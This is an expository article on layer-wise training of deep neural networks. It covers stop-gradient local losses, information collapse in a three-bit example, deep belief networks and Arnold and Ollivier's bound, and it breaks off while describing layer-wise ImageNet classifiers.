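# Layer-wise training of deep networks: can each layer learn from its own loss and still serve the whole network?

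## What layer-wise training is, and when a layer is optimal for the whole network

Layer-wise training is a family of methods for training deep neural networks in which each layer, or each block of consecutive layers, learns from its own loss and receives no error signal from later layers. The standard method, end-to-end training, trains all the layers together from a single loss at the network's output. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2019) traces the layer-wise idea to work by Ivakhnenko and Lapa in 1965. In the 2000s, researchers used it mainly to give deep networks a good starting point before end-to-end training. More recently, they have tried it as a full replacement for end-to-end training, first on image classifiers and then on language models.

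The layer that does best on its own loss may not be the best one for the finished network. Most of the research therefore concerns how much worse a network performs when trained layer by layer than when trained end to end.

### Networks, losses and end-to-end training

A deep network is a chain of functions. The first layer takes the input, say the pixels of an image, combines them using a table of adjustable numbers, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The second layer takes the resulting list of numbers as its input, and so on until the last layer produces a prediction. The output of a layer inside the network is an intermediate representation. If we group the layers into K blocks and write θₖ for the adjustable numbers (the parameters) of block k, then the network starts from the input, h₀ = x, and computes

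hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁; θₖ)

for each block in turn.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the examples. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A classifier that always gives 50% to each of two labels has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and one that always gives 100% to the correct label has a loss of zero.

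One step of end-to-end training has a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass sends examples through the whole network and computes the loss at the end. The backward pass, called backpropagation, applies the chain rule from the output back to the input to find the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Every parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for an early block is computed through all the later blocks, so the early block changes in the direction that improves the final output, given what the later blocks currently do with its representation.

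### Cutting the chain

Layer-wise training cuts this path with a stop-gradient operation (sg). In the forward pass sg[h] equals h, but the backward pass treats its derivative as zero, so no error signal gets past it. (In the programming library PyTorch, this operation is called "detach".) Every block after the first then computes hₖ = fₖ(sg[hₖ₋₁]; θₖ). Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, split language models in this way and point out that the forward pass computes exactly the same values as in the uncut network. With K=1 there is nothing to cut, and the method is end-to-end training.

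A block that receives no error signal from later blocks needs another way to learn. Usually this is an auxiliary head gₖ, a small extra network that predicts the label directly from hₖ. The head's cross-entropy is the block's local loss, and the block and its head train together to lower it. The head is discarded after training. The last block needs no auxiliary head because it has the network's output layer.

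The simplest head is linear and computes a weighted sum of the numbers in hₖ for each class. It trains the block to increase linear separability, which is how well a linear classifier can read the label from the representation. Belilovsky and colleagues also use heads with one or two hidden layers, which train the block to produce good input for a shallow network. A local loss can also be computed without a head. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues, 2026) assigns each class its own group of a layer's output channels and computes the prediction from the strength and spatial variation of each group's response.

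The blocks can learn one after another or all at once. Sequential training goes like this:

1. Train block 1 together with its auxiliary head until the local loss stops improving.
2. Freeze block 1 and discard the head.
3. Run the training examples through the frozen block. The outputs become the training inputs for block 2, which gets a fresh head.
4. Repeat up to the last block, which trains with the real output layer.

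In simultaneous training, all the blocks learn on every batch. Block 1 computes its output, passes a copy forward with the gradient stopped, and updates its parameters from its local loss while block 2 is already working on the copy. *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2019) studies this version for convolutional networks. Unlike in sequential training, the inputs to block 2 keep shifting for as long as block 1 is still learning. The paper proves, under standard assumptions, that block 2's gradient still shrinks towards zero if the distribution of its inputs settles fast enough. This result concerns only block 2's own loss, so it doesn't show whether the blocks work well together.

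### Why anyone would want this

In end-to-end training, a block must keep its activations (the intermediate numbers it computed) in memory until the error signal has come back through every later block. It also cannot update its weights until then, a constraint called update locking. As a result, a model spread over many processors needs a lot of memory, and its processors spend a lot of time waiting.

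Training each block of a network on its own loss saves memory but adds computation. Moon and colleagues divided a language model of about 400 million parameters into four blocks and measured what one block and its head need on one processor. Memory for activations fell from 27.7 GiB to between 12.4 and 13.4 GiB, depending on the head. Processors also send data only forward, and each block can update independently. But the heads take extra computation, mostly because each one scores every word piece in the vocabulary. With four blocks, the heads added 39% to the training compute for one head design and 48% for another.

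Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, report a similar trade-off for their variant. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using four blocks cut peak memory per processor from 48.9 to 20.9 GB. When every processor held the whole model, training slowed from 76,000 to 63,000 tokens per second. When each processor held a different part of the model, they used the freed memory for larger batches and reached up to 1.44 times the best throughput they measured for backpropagation with the model divided the same way.

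Some hardware cannot easily send errors backward. Analog in-memory chips multiply matrices inside the memory array, and designers build them to run trained networks in one direction. Backpropagation would need to read the arrays in reverse, which takes additional precise circuitry. Dupuis and colleagues simulated layer-by-layer training on such chips, using the measured behaviour of 1,189 phase-change memory devices and 1,268 memristors (two kinds of analog memory cell). On SVHN, a set of images of digits, their local rule reached 82.5% accuracy on the phase-change devices against 82.2% for backpropagation, and it used 6.4 programming pulses per device against 378. On the much noisier memristors, it reached 84.9% against 31.5% for backpropagation. With precise arithmetic, backpropagation did better, reaching 86.3% against 83.7% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes.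 So the local rule does better where errors in writing the weights would otherwise compound from layer to layer.

*Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (Duan and Príncipe, 2021) adds an engineering motive. Programmers build and test software in parts, but a network trained end to end is a single unit, so it is hard to tell which part is at fault when it performs badly.

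### Optimal lower blocks

Take a network of two blocks. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, set the two objectives side by side, and for this case they come to the following, with γ₁ standing for the parameters of the auxiliary head:

| Method | What training tries to minimise |
|---|---|
| End-to-end | L(θ₁, θ₂), the loss of f₂(f₁(x)) at the output |
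| Layer-wise | L₁(θ₁, γ₁) + L₂(θ₂), where L₁ is the loss of g₁(f₁(x)) and L₂ is the loss of f₂(sg[f₁(x)]) |

L₂ depends on θ₁ because block 2 takes block 1's output as its input, but the stop-gradient removes that dependence from the updates. Each block therefore reduces its own loss and treats the earlier blocks as given. The plus sign is a little misleading, because the blocks are not trained jointly to minimize the sum.

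When has the first block come out right? It would be too strict to require the same parameters that end-to-end training would have found, since a later block can compensate for many differences, such as a reordering of the numbers it receives. What matters is whether the rest of the network can still do its job. So fix θ₁, and let the later block do as well as it possibly can:

V(θ₁) = min over θ₂ of L(θ₁, θ₂)

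The setting θ₁ is an optimal lower block if V(θ₁) equals the lowest loss that the whole network can reach with any parameters. Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020), in *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, define the set of optimal lower blocks equivalently, as the first modules that minimise the overall loss when combined with some second module. If training the first block produces any member of this set, one can freeze that block and train the second in the ordinary way without raising the lowest loss the network can reach.

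This definition doesn't require the first block to predict the label well. A block that copied its input unchanged would be optimal if the later block were powerful enough on its own. Arnold and Ollivier (2012), in *Layer-wise training of deep generative models*, apply the same optimistic standard to networks that model unlabeled data. They judge a bottom layer by the result it would give with the best conceivable layers on top, and call the best-scoring layer the "best optimistic lower layer". That layer belongs to a globally optimal network only if the actual upper layers can achieve the assumed result.

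Now compare what the local loss measures. For a fixed θ₁, the best the auxiliary head can do is

U(θ₁) = min over γ₁ of L₁(θ₁, γ₁)

U is V with the head in place of the later block. If the head had the same form as the later block, U and V would be equal, and a first block that minimised its local loss would be optimal for the whole network. But the head would then be as large as the later block, which would remove most of the reason for training layer by layer. In practice the head is smaller, and the later block can normally compute anything the head can, so U is at least as large as V.

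The local loss is too pessimistic, but this would do no harm if it overstated the loss of every possible first block by the same amount, because their ranking would stay the same and training would still pick an optimal one. It becomes a problem when the local loss overstates the loss of some blocks much more than others.

Yin and colleagues describe the mismatch in terms of the gradient. In end-to-end training, the gradient at hₖ is the product of three factors: the error in the predicted probabilities, the final linear map from representation to scores, and the derivative of all the blocks after hₖ. Conventional local training replaces all three with the local head's versions.

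### A three-bit example

A small example shows how far the two can diverge. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label y is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A third bit, x₃, is a noisy copy of y that matches it 80% of the time. The first layer trains with a linear head and can pass on only two of the three bits, without combining them. The later layers can compute any function.

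Suppose the layer passes on x₁ and x₂. These determine the label completely, but the best linear head under cross-entropy ignores both bits and predicts 50% every time, with a loss of 0.693 nats. If each bit is coded as −1 or +1, flipping both leaves the label unchanged, so a head with weights (a, b) has the same loss as one with weights (−a, −b). Cross-entropy is convex in the head's weights, so the midpoint of these two settings, (0, 0), is at least as good as either. Kang finds the same constant prediction of one half under squared error in the lecture slides *L2 deep feedforward networks*. If we score the head by accuracy instead, it can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which gives 75%.

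Suppose instead it passes on x₃ and one of the others, say x₁. Because x₂ is a fair coin, x₁ alone carries no information about y, with or without x₃. The best prediction is to trust x₃ with probability 0.8. The loss is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.179 + 0.322 ≈ 0.500 nats

and the accuracy is 80%. The local loss is lower, so the layer keeps x₃ and drops one of the bits that mattered. From then on no later layer, however large, can exceed 80%, while the pair (x₁, x₂) would have allowed 100%. In the notation above, U for the pair (x₁, x₂) is 0.693 and V is 0, and for a pair with x₃ both are 0.500.

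This is a small example of information collapse, the loss in an early block of information about the label that later blocks could have used. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define the information that a restricted family of predictors can use as the amount by which seeing the data reduces the family's lowest loss. By this definition, the pair (x₁, x₂) contains no usable information for linear predictors, while x₃ contains 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats. For unrestricted predictors, the pair contains the full 0.693 nats.

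Xu and colleagues compare such data to an encrypted message, which is useless until decrypted. Computation can make information usable in this way, which is much of what the layers of a deep network are for, but it cannot recover information that an earlier layer has discarded. A linear head in effect rewards the first layer for discarding the encrypted message and keeping less reliable information about its contents that the head can use directly.

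Other greedy learners can be misled in the same way. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, built a task with four useful bits, one random bit and one bit that matched the label 75% of the time. Several standard decision-tree algorithms, which choose one question at a time, put the correlated bit at the root, and their trees were less accurate than trees grown without that bit. A procedure that tested sets of features by the accuracy of the finished tree reduced the error from 18.8% to zero.

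Two changes can each repair the three-bit network. The first is to give the head a hidden layer with two units, one that computes "x₁ or x₂" and one that computes "x₁ and x₂". Subtracting the second output from the first gives the exclusive or, so the loss for the pair (x₁, x₂) can come as close to zero as we like. If the layer keeps a pair that includes x₃ instead, the loss stays at 0.500 because no head can recover the missing bit. The layer therefore keeps x₁ and x₂. The second change is to give the layer room for all three bits.

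| Bits passed on | Lowest loss, linear head | Lowest loss, head with a hidden layer | Best accuracy with any later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 0.693 | 0 | 100% |
| x₃ and one other | 0.500 | 0.500 | 80% |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.500 | 0 | 100% |

The extra room works for a different reason than the better head, and it is more fragile. With a linear head, the local loss is 0.500 whether or not the layer keeps both x₁ and x₂ along with x₃, so the loss doesn't reward keeping them. The layer in this example keeps them only because it passes on everything it has room for. A real layer may not, because its weights are free to shrink.

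Sakamoto and Sato analyse a case where a layer trained on its own loss does not serve the whole network. Their inputs are points in the plane. One class lies at distance 3 from the origin, mostly to the right, and the other at distance 1, mostly to the left, so distance alone separates them perfectly. The first layer multiplies each point by a two-by-two matrix, which can keep both coordinates, and is trained with a linear head and a penalty on large weights. The head uses only the horizontal direction, so the penalty shrinks the vertical one to zero. All the points end up on a line, and the two classes become indistinguishable near the origin.

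They suspect that something similar happens in real networks. In a five-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with linear heads, a statistical measure of how strongly the first layer's output depends on the input and on the label rose and then fell. The network reached 59.2% test accuracy, compared with 62.5% when trained end to end. When they gave the first layer a two-layer head, the measure no longer fell. That fits the three-bit example, though they caution that their analysis covers only linear heads. In larger networks, a gap with end-to-end training remained even with two-layer heads.

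## Deep belief networks: generative models built one layer at a time

Interest in layer-wise training revived in 2006 with networks that generate data rather than classify it. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, built a model of handwritten digits one layer at a time. They proved that each added layer can only raise a lower bound on how well the whole model fits its data. Their proof doesn't show whether the lower layers are the right ones for the layers above. Arnold and Ollivier later found a way to train the bottom layer that guarantees it is the right one, under a demanding condition.

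### Generative models and hidden variables

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible data point, such as every small black-and-white image, and can generate new ones. Training tries to raise the log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the training examples. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, so a higher log-likelihood means a lower loss.

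Deep generative models use hidden variables, which never appear in the data but help to account for them. In a model of digits, a hidden variable might record whether the stroke slants. The model picks a hidden state h and then picks the data x given that state, so the probability of x is a sum over hidden states:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h; θ₁) P(h; θ₂)

The bottom layer, with parameters θ₁, turns hidden states into data. The upper layers, with parameters θ₂, determine P(h), the probability of each hidden state h. In a deeper model, P(h) is itself a sum of this kind over the hidden variables in the next layer up.

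End-to-end training would follow the gradient of the log-likelihood. For the bottom layer, this is the gradient of log P(x | h), averaged over the hidden states according to how probable each one is given x. Hinton and colleagues show why that average is hard to compute with the example of a house that suddenly jumps. Either an earthquake or a truck could have caused it, and the odds against each are e¹⁰ to one, or about 22,000 to one. Once the house has jumped, one of them very probably happened, but it is very unlikely that both did, so evidence for the earthquake makes the truck unlikely. Observing the jump therefore makes two independent causes strongly dependent. In a network with hundreds of hidden units, these dependencies make it impractical to work out which hidden states explain an image.

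### The restricted Boltzmann machine

Hinton and colleagues built their network from a simpler model that doesn't have this problem, the restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Every unit is either 0 or 1. Each visible unit is connected to every hidden unit, and each connection has one weight that works in both directions. Units in the same layer aren't connected.

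In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) defines the goodness of a configuration as the sum of the weights between pairs of active units. The energy is minus the goodness, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(−energy). (Real models also have a bias for each unit, which adds to the goodness whenever that unit is on.) In a machine with one visible unit, one hidden unit and a weight of 2 between them, the energy is −2 when both units are on and 0 in the other three configurations. The machine is therefore in the "both on" state with probability e² / (e² + 3) ≈ 0.71, and in each of the others with probability 0.10.

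Since the hidden units have no connections to each other, each one turns on independently once the visible units are fixed. Its probability of turning on is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the total weighted input it receives. In the example, the hidden unit turns on with probability 0.88 when the visible unit is on. One pass is enough to compute these probabilities exactly.

The learning rule uses the gradient of the log-likelihood, which for each weight is the difference between two averages. The first is how often the two connected units are on together when training data fill the visible layer, and the second is how often they are on together when the machine runs freely. The second average is slow to measure because the machine has to update its two layers in turn many times before its statistics settle. A shortcut called contrastive divergence instead updates the hidden units from the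 data, reconstructs the visible units from them, updates the hidden units once more and takes the average there.

### Stacking the machines

The weights of a restricted Boltzmann machine determine both P(x | h) and P(h). Hinton and colleagues kept P(x | h) and replaced P(h) with a better model. After training each machine, they froze its weights and used the hidden states it inferred for the training examples as data for the next machine.

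The finished stack is called a deep belief net. Its top two layers remain a restricted Boltzmann machine, and each layer below only passes states downward. The network generates an image by running the top machine until it settles and then making a single pass down to the pixels.

The guarantee rests on an identity that holds for any rule Q(h | x) for guessing hidden states from data:

log P(x) = F(x) + KL( Q(h | x) ‖ P(h | x) )

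F(x) = Σₕ Q(h | x) [log P(h) + log P(x | h)] − Σₕ Q(h | x) log Q(h | x)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. F is therefore a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and equals it when Q gives each hidden state its true probability given the data.

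The new machine starts as an upside-down copy of the old one. Its visible units are the old hidden units, it has as many hidden units as the old machine had visible ones, and it uses the same weights. It gives h the same distribution as the old machine did, so the model as a whole hasn't changed, the old inference rule is still exact, and F equals the log-likelihood. Training the new machine changes only P(h), which enters F through the single term Σₕ Q(h | x) log P(h). Averaged over the data, this term is the new machine's log-likelihood on the hidden states it receives, so any improvement in its local objective raises F by the same amount.

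Suppose the single machine has a log-likelihood of −90 nats, and training the new one raises F to −86. The true log-likelihood is then at least −86. It can still go down during training, for example from −84 to −85, if Q becomes more accurate. But it can't fall below F, so it can't fall below the −90 it started from.

For a third layer the guarantee is weaker. By then the bottom layer's inference rule is no longer exact, so F lies below the true log-likelihood. Adding another upside-down copy and training it can't lower F, but the log-likelihood itself may drop. The proof also assumes exact maximum-likelihood training, and contrastive divergence is only approximate. The theorem motivated Hinton and colleagues' digit network but doesn't apply to it, because they trained it with contrastive divergence and its hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units didn't have the sizes that upside-down copies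 would need.

### Why the lower layer is not optimal

The proof compares the taller stack only with the shorter one, not with the best network of the taller stack's shape, so it can't show that the bottom layer is an optimal lower block.

Hinton and colleagues write that learning a deep belief network one layer at a time is "efficient but not optimal". They show that a restricted Boltzmann machine is equivalent to an infinitely deep network in which every layer has the same weights. Training the bottom machine therefore finds the best weights on the assumption that all the layers above will share them. The next step gives those layers different weights, and the lower weights and the inference rule then no longer suit them.

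Their results on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, suggest how much accuracy is lost by training each layer separately. They trained the network on 44,000 images, one layer at a time with 30 passes over the data for each layer, and included the labels as extra inputs to the top machine. It then misclassified 2.49% of the 10,000 test images. They went on to adjust all the weights together for 300 passes, alternating upward and downward sweeps through the network so that the upper layers could influence the lower ones. This fine-tuning reduced the error to 1.39%, and further training on all 60,000 training images reduced it to 1.25%. The best comparable networks trained with backpropagation had error rates of 1.51% and 1.53%, and a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) had 1.4%.

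Fine-tuning on the same training images thus removed 110 of the 249 errors. Some of that gain may have come from the extra passes rather than from training the layers together, since the greedy phase was much shorter. The comparison also measures classification, although the layers had been trained to model images.

### Pretraining as a starting point for classifiers

In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, a 2006 technical report that became a conference paper in 2007, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues asked which part of this procedure mattered. They used layer-wise training only to initialise a classifier, then trained the whole network end to end on the labels.

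They tried three ways of pretraining a layer. One was the restricted Boltzmann machine. Another was the auto-encoder, a small network that turns its input into a hidden representation and tries to reconstruct the input from it. The last was supervised: sequential training in which each new hidden layer learned from the labels through an auxiliary head. They report these error rates on MNIST:

| Network and starting point | Training error | Test error |
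|---|---|---|
| Deep, restricted Boltzmann machines | 0% | 1.4% |
| Deep, auto-encoders | 0% | 1.4% |
| Deep, supervised layer by layer | 0% | 2.0% |
| Deep, no pretraining | 0.004% | 2.4% |
| Shallow, no pretraining | 0.004% | 1.9% |

Without pretraining, the deep network did worse than the shallow one. Supervised pretraining narrowed the gap but left the deep network slightly behind. The deep network beat the shallow one only with the two unsupervised methods. Bengio and colleagues suggested that unsupervised learning helps because it preserves information from the input. This fits the three-bit example, in which a layer trained to help a weak classifier discarded bits that later layers needed. A layer that has to reconstruct its input is less free to discard such information.

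Bengio and colleagues thought that pretraining works by making a hard optimisation problem easier. The MNIST results are weak evidence for that, because every network fitted the training images almost perfectly and the networks differed in how well they did on new images.

Optimisation mattered more in another of their tests, which was to predict a target based on cotton futures prices from 13 averages of past returns. A deep network without pretraining had an error rate of 45.2% on its training data and 43.0% on test data. Unsupervised pretraining with units suited to continuous inputs reduced the test error to 35.8%, and also using the labels to pretrain the first layer reduced it to 31.4%. On this task, the structure of the inputs gave little indication of what the target depended on, so a layer trained only to model the inputs could use its capacity on features that didn't help predict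 the target. On a second dataset, about abalone, using the labels to pretrain the first layer made almost no difference (a mean squared error of 4.18 against 4.19).

Unsupervised losses can therefore be misleading too, because they favour whatever accounts for most of the input, which may not be what the finished network needs.

### Why pretraining went out of use

Between 2006 and 2011, several laboratories pretrained networks with stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines and then trained them with backpropagation. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton recounts that two of his students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, used the method in 2009 to beat existing systems at recognising fragments of speech sounds. In 2012, Google put speech recognition based on it into production.

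By then many researchers believed that deep networks trained from random weights got stuck. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012) calls the places where this happens "effective local minima", where training makes no visible progress although a better optimiser might still find a way down. Pretraining helped by starting the network from better weights, and researchers no longer needed it once they found other ways to initialise them. Hinton compares restricted Boltzmann machines to enzymes, which make a transition possible and aren't needed after it.

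Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) write in *Representation Learning*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, that fully connected deep networks don't need greedy pretraining, though it was the first method to train them successfully. By then, they write, researchers had largely abandoned unsupervised pretraining except for language, where they could pretrain once on billions of unlabelled words and reuse the result. The method had lost its role as a starting point for end-to-end training, but this didn't settle whether a network could do without end-to-end training altogether.

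### Training the bottom layer for the best possible upper layers

Training a bottom layer without the rest of the network requires an assumption about the layers that will come later. Training it as a restricted Boltzmann machine amounts to assuming that those layers will share its weights. Arnold and Ollivier instead assume that the later layers will perform as well as possible.

Fix the bottom layer θ₁, and allow any distribution Q over the hidden states, whether or not the real upper layers could produce it. The score of the bottom layer is

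M(θ₁) = max over Q of E[ log Σₕ P(x | h; θ₁) Q(h) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The Q that achieves the maximum is the best latent marginal. It describes how often each hidden state should occur if this bottom layer is to fit the data as well as it can. The score that the real network can reach with the same bottom layer is

A(θ₁) = max over θ₂ of E[ log Σₕ P(x | h; θ₁) P(h; θ₂) ]

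A is V from the definition of an optimal lower block, with the sign reversed because higher is now better. M is never lower than A, so any error in M makes a block look better than it is, whereas a classifier's auxiliary head normally makes a block look worse than it is.

Searching over Q directly is awkward, so Arnold and Ollivier search over inference models q(h | x), which guess hidden states from data. Running such a model over the training set gives a distribution of hidden states:

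q_D(h) = Σₓ q(h | x) P_D(x)

Here P_D is the distribution of the training data. This form doesn't restrict the search, because any Q can be written this way by making q equal to Q for every x.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a bottom layer θ̂₁ and an inference model q̂ that together maximise E[log Σₕ P(x | h; θ₁) q_D(h)] over all bottom layers and all inference models. It has two parts:

- If some setting of the upper layers produces the distribution q̂_D exactly, that setting and θ̂₁ together form a globally optimal network.
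- For any setting θ₂ of the upper layers, the log-likelihood of the network (θ̂₁, θ₂) is at most KL(q̂_D ‖ P(h; θ₂)) below the global optimum.

The first part follows from a short chain. For every bottom layer θ₁,

A(θ₁) ≤ M(θ₁) ≤ M(θ̂₁) = A(θ̂₁)

The first step holds because A takes its maximum over fewer distributions than M. The second holds because θ̂₁ was trained to maximise M. The final equality holds under the assumption that the upper layers can produce the best latent marginal. Therefore, no bottom layer can reach a higher A than θ̂₁.

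For the second part, drop that assumption. The global optimum is the largest value of A, so it is at most M(θ̂₁). The network's shortfall is therefore at most the difference between M(θ̂₁) and the log-likelihood it actually reaches, which is the average over the data of

log [ Σₕ P(x | h) q̂_D(h) / Σₕ P(x | h) P(h; θ₂) ]

The log-sum inequality, a standard result, bounds this by the average of log(q̂_D(h) / P(h; θ₂)) over the hidden states h inferred from x. We then average over x drawn from the data. The hidden states inferred this way usually don't have the distribution we assumed at the start, but for the best latent marginal they do. If they didn't, we could raise the log-likelihood by replacing the assumed distribution with the inferred one, which is one step of expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables. The average is therefore taken over q̂_D itself,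 and the result is the KL divergence.

Take two hidden states with a target of (0.5, 0.5), and suppose the upper layers learn (0.6, 0.4). The bound is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.020 nats

The actual loss can be smaller. Suppose the data are single bits, half of them ones, and the bottom layer outputs a 1 with probability 0.9 from one hidden state and 0.1 from the other. If the learned distribution gives the first state probability 0.6, the model produces ones 58% of the time. The loss is only 0.013 nats, because the noise in the bottom layer reduces the error's effect on the output.

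The bound depends on the target distribution and on what the upper layers learned, and computing it doesn't require knowing the global optimum. It also gives the upper layers their training objective, since minimising the KL divergence is the same as maximising their log-likelihood on hidden states drawn from q̂_D. This is the original problem moved up one layer, so the procedure can be repeated.

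### When the bound fails

Arnold and Ollivier warn that the bound is valid only if q̂ is the true optimum over all possible inference models. They say the bound may be of limited practical use because, in practice, researchers choose q from a limited family and train it with a heuristic.

An invented example with two possible bottom layers shows what can go wrong. In this example, real upper layers could produce the best latent marginal for either one.

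| Bottom layer | Score with the best inference model | Score with a limited inference model |
|---|---|---|
| a | −80 | −85 |
| b | −82 | −82 |

Training with the limited model picks b. The upper layers may then match b's target perfectly, making the KL divergence zero, yet the network is still 2 nats worse than the one built on a. No measurement of the upper layers can reveal that b was the wrong choice. The argument fails at the step M(θ₁) ≤ M(θ̂₁), because training no longer maximises M.

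The condition is slightly less strict than it looks, because the inference models only have to be able to produce every overall distribution of hidden states, not every conditional distribution. Arnold and Ollivier therefore recommend making the inference model q as rich as possible. This doesn't enlarge the final generative model, which doesn't include q, just as a final classifier doesn't include its auxiliary heads.

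If the hidden layer is as wide as the data, one perfect but useless solution is for the bottom layer to copy its input and leave the whole problem to the upper layers. The method is designed for networks whose upper layers become progressively simpler.

### Auto-encoders as a lower bound

The theorem also gives a reason why auto-encoders work as layers of a generative model. An auto-encoder has an encoder, which plays the part of q(h | x), and a decoder, which plays the part of P(x | h). Substituting the definition of q_D into the model gives

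P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) Σₓ′ q(h | x′) P_D(x′)

where x′ runs over all the training examples. Every term is zero or positive, so keeping only the terms with x′ = x can only make the sum smaller:

P(x) ≥ Σₕ P(x | h) q(h | x) P_D(x)

The right-hand side, apart from the fixed factor P_D(x), is the probability of encoding x and then decoding it back to x. Auto-encoder training maximises this, so it raises a lower bound on the criterion in Theorem 1.

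The two sums are close if different examples almost never share a hidden state. Suppose instead that the training set has four images and the encoder sends two of them to the same hidden state, from which the decoder produces each with probability ½. The full sum gives each of these two images a probability of ½ × (¼ + ¼) = ¼, which matches its frequency in the training set. The auto-encoder's sum gives ½ × ¼ = ⅛, which is 0.693 nats lower in log-probability. Training an auto-encoder therefore favors keeping the two images apart, even when a good generative model would treat them as random variations of one thing.

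### Experiments with rich inference

Arnold and Ollivier tested their procedure on data small enough to compute the log-likelihood exactly. CMNIST is the central 10 × 10 pixels of 12,000 MNIST images, split equally into training, validation and test sets. TEA has 243 images, 81 in each set, of a stylised teapot and five cups that always hold the same total amount of liquid. A model that gives all 10 × 10 binary images the same probability scores −69.31 nats. A model that treats the pixels as independent scores −67.38 on CMNIST and −49.27 on TEA. A model gets the best possible score on TEA, −5.49, by giving each of the 243 images a probability of 1/243.

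They compared three ways of training a generative model with two hidden layers. The top was always a restricted Boltzmann machine. The bottom was either another restricted Boltzmann machine, an ordinary auto-encoder, or an auto-encoder with rich inference. The rich-inference encoder had an extra hidden layer of up to 500 units, while the generative model had at most 16 units in each hidden layer. They trained 1,000 models per method with randomly chosen settings, then compared the models on validation data at equal numbers of generative parameters.

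The auto-encoders with rich inference consistently did better than the stacked Boltzmann machines on both datasets. The best ordinary auto-encoders came close to the stacked machines, but most did badly. All three methods beat a single restricted Boltzmann machine, as expected on data that need depth. The rich and ordinary auto-encoders searched the same set of generative models, so the richer encoder led training to better parameters for the same model. The experiment doesn't measure the gap with joint training, because Arnold and Ollivier found full gradient ascent on the log-likelihood intractable and used the stacked machines as the reference instead.

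They also checked whether the first layer's score predicts the finished network's result. For each trained model, they estimated M using the inference model that training had produced. On the training data, this estimate predicted the final log-likelihood well for the stacked machines and for the auto-encoders with rich inference. Models with only one layer had a log-likelihood below the estimate, so the difference can show whether another layer would help.

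The estimate was too optimistic on validation data for TEA, which had only 81 training images, but it still ranked the models usefully. Computing it on the validation images made it more accurate. Using the estimate to choose settings such as layer sizes could save a lot of computation. With three layers and ten possible settings for each, testing every full network takes 1,000 training runs, while choosing the best setting for each layer before training the next takes 30.

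The exact calculation sums over every hidden state. There are at most 65,536 states for 16 units, but the sum quickly becomes infeasible for larger layers. Arnold and Ollivier tested an approximation that draws a single sample from the inference model for each example, and it agreed well with the exact values on both datasets.

They expect some loss each time the procedure moves up a layer, because the inference model is imperfect and the upper layers don't quite match their target. They call these losses irrecoverable within the layer-wise procedure and recommend fine-tuning several layers together to recover them. Their models had just one layer below the top machine, so they didn't try joint fine-tuning or measure how the losses add up in a deeper network.

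## An ImageNet classifier trained one layer at a time, and how errors add up across layers

In 2019, Belilovsky and colleagues studied how the losses at each layer add up in deep image classifiers, which Arnold and Ollivier had not measured. They trained networks of up to eleven layers one layer at a time on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes, without training the layers together afterwards. The accuracy of one network came within 0.3 percentage points of that of the same network trained end to end. They also proved a bound on how much small training errors can make a network differ from one whose layers were all trained perfectly.

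Earlier alternatives to backpropagation had done badly on ImageNet. Feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through fixed random weights, reached 6.6% accuracy on a network that reached 50.9% with backpropagation. A form of target propagation, which gives each layer a target output instead of a gradient, reached 1.6%, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation. Researchers had tried supervised layer-wise training mainly on smaller image sets. Their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 82%, no better than a linear classifier using hand-designed features.

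### One convolution at a time

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. In these networks every filter covers 3 × 3 positions. If xⱼ is the representation after j layers, the next layer computes

xⱼ₊₁ = ρ(Wⱼ Pⱼ xⱼ)

Here Pⱼ either halves the resolution or does nothing, Wⱼ is the convolution with its biases, and ρ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

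The layers are trained one after another, each for 50 passes over the data on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The last head stays in the finished network.

The number k counts the hidden layers that train at each step: the new layer and any in its auxiliary head. With k = 1 the head is linear. It averages each feature map within each quarter of the image and computes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. With k = 2 the head has one convolutional layer before the averaging, and with k = 3 it has two. For the head on the first ImageNet layer, the averaging cuts the number of weights per class from about 3.2 million (256 × 112 × 112) to 1,024 (256 × 4).

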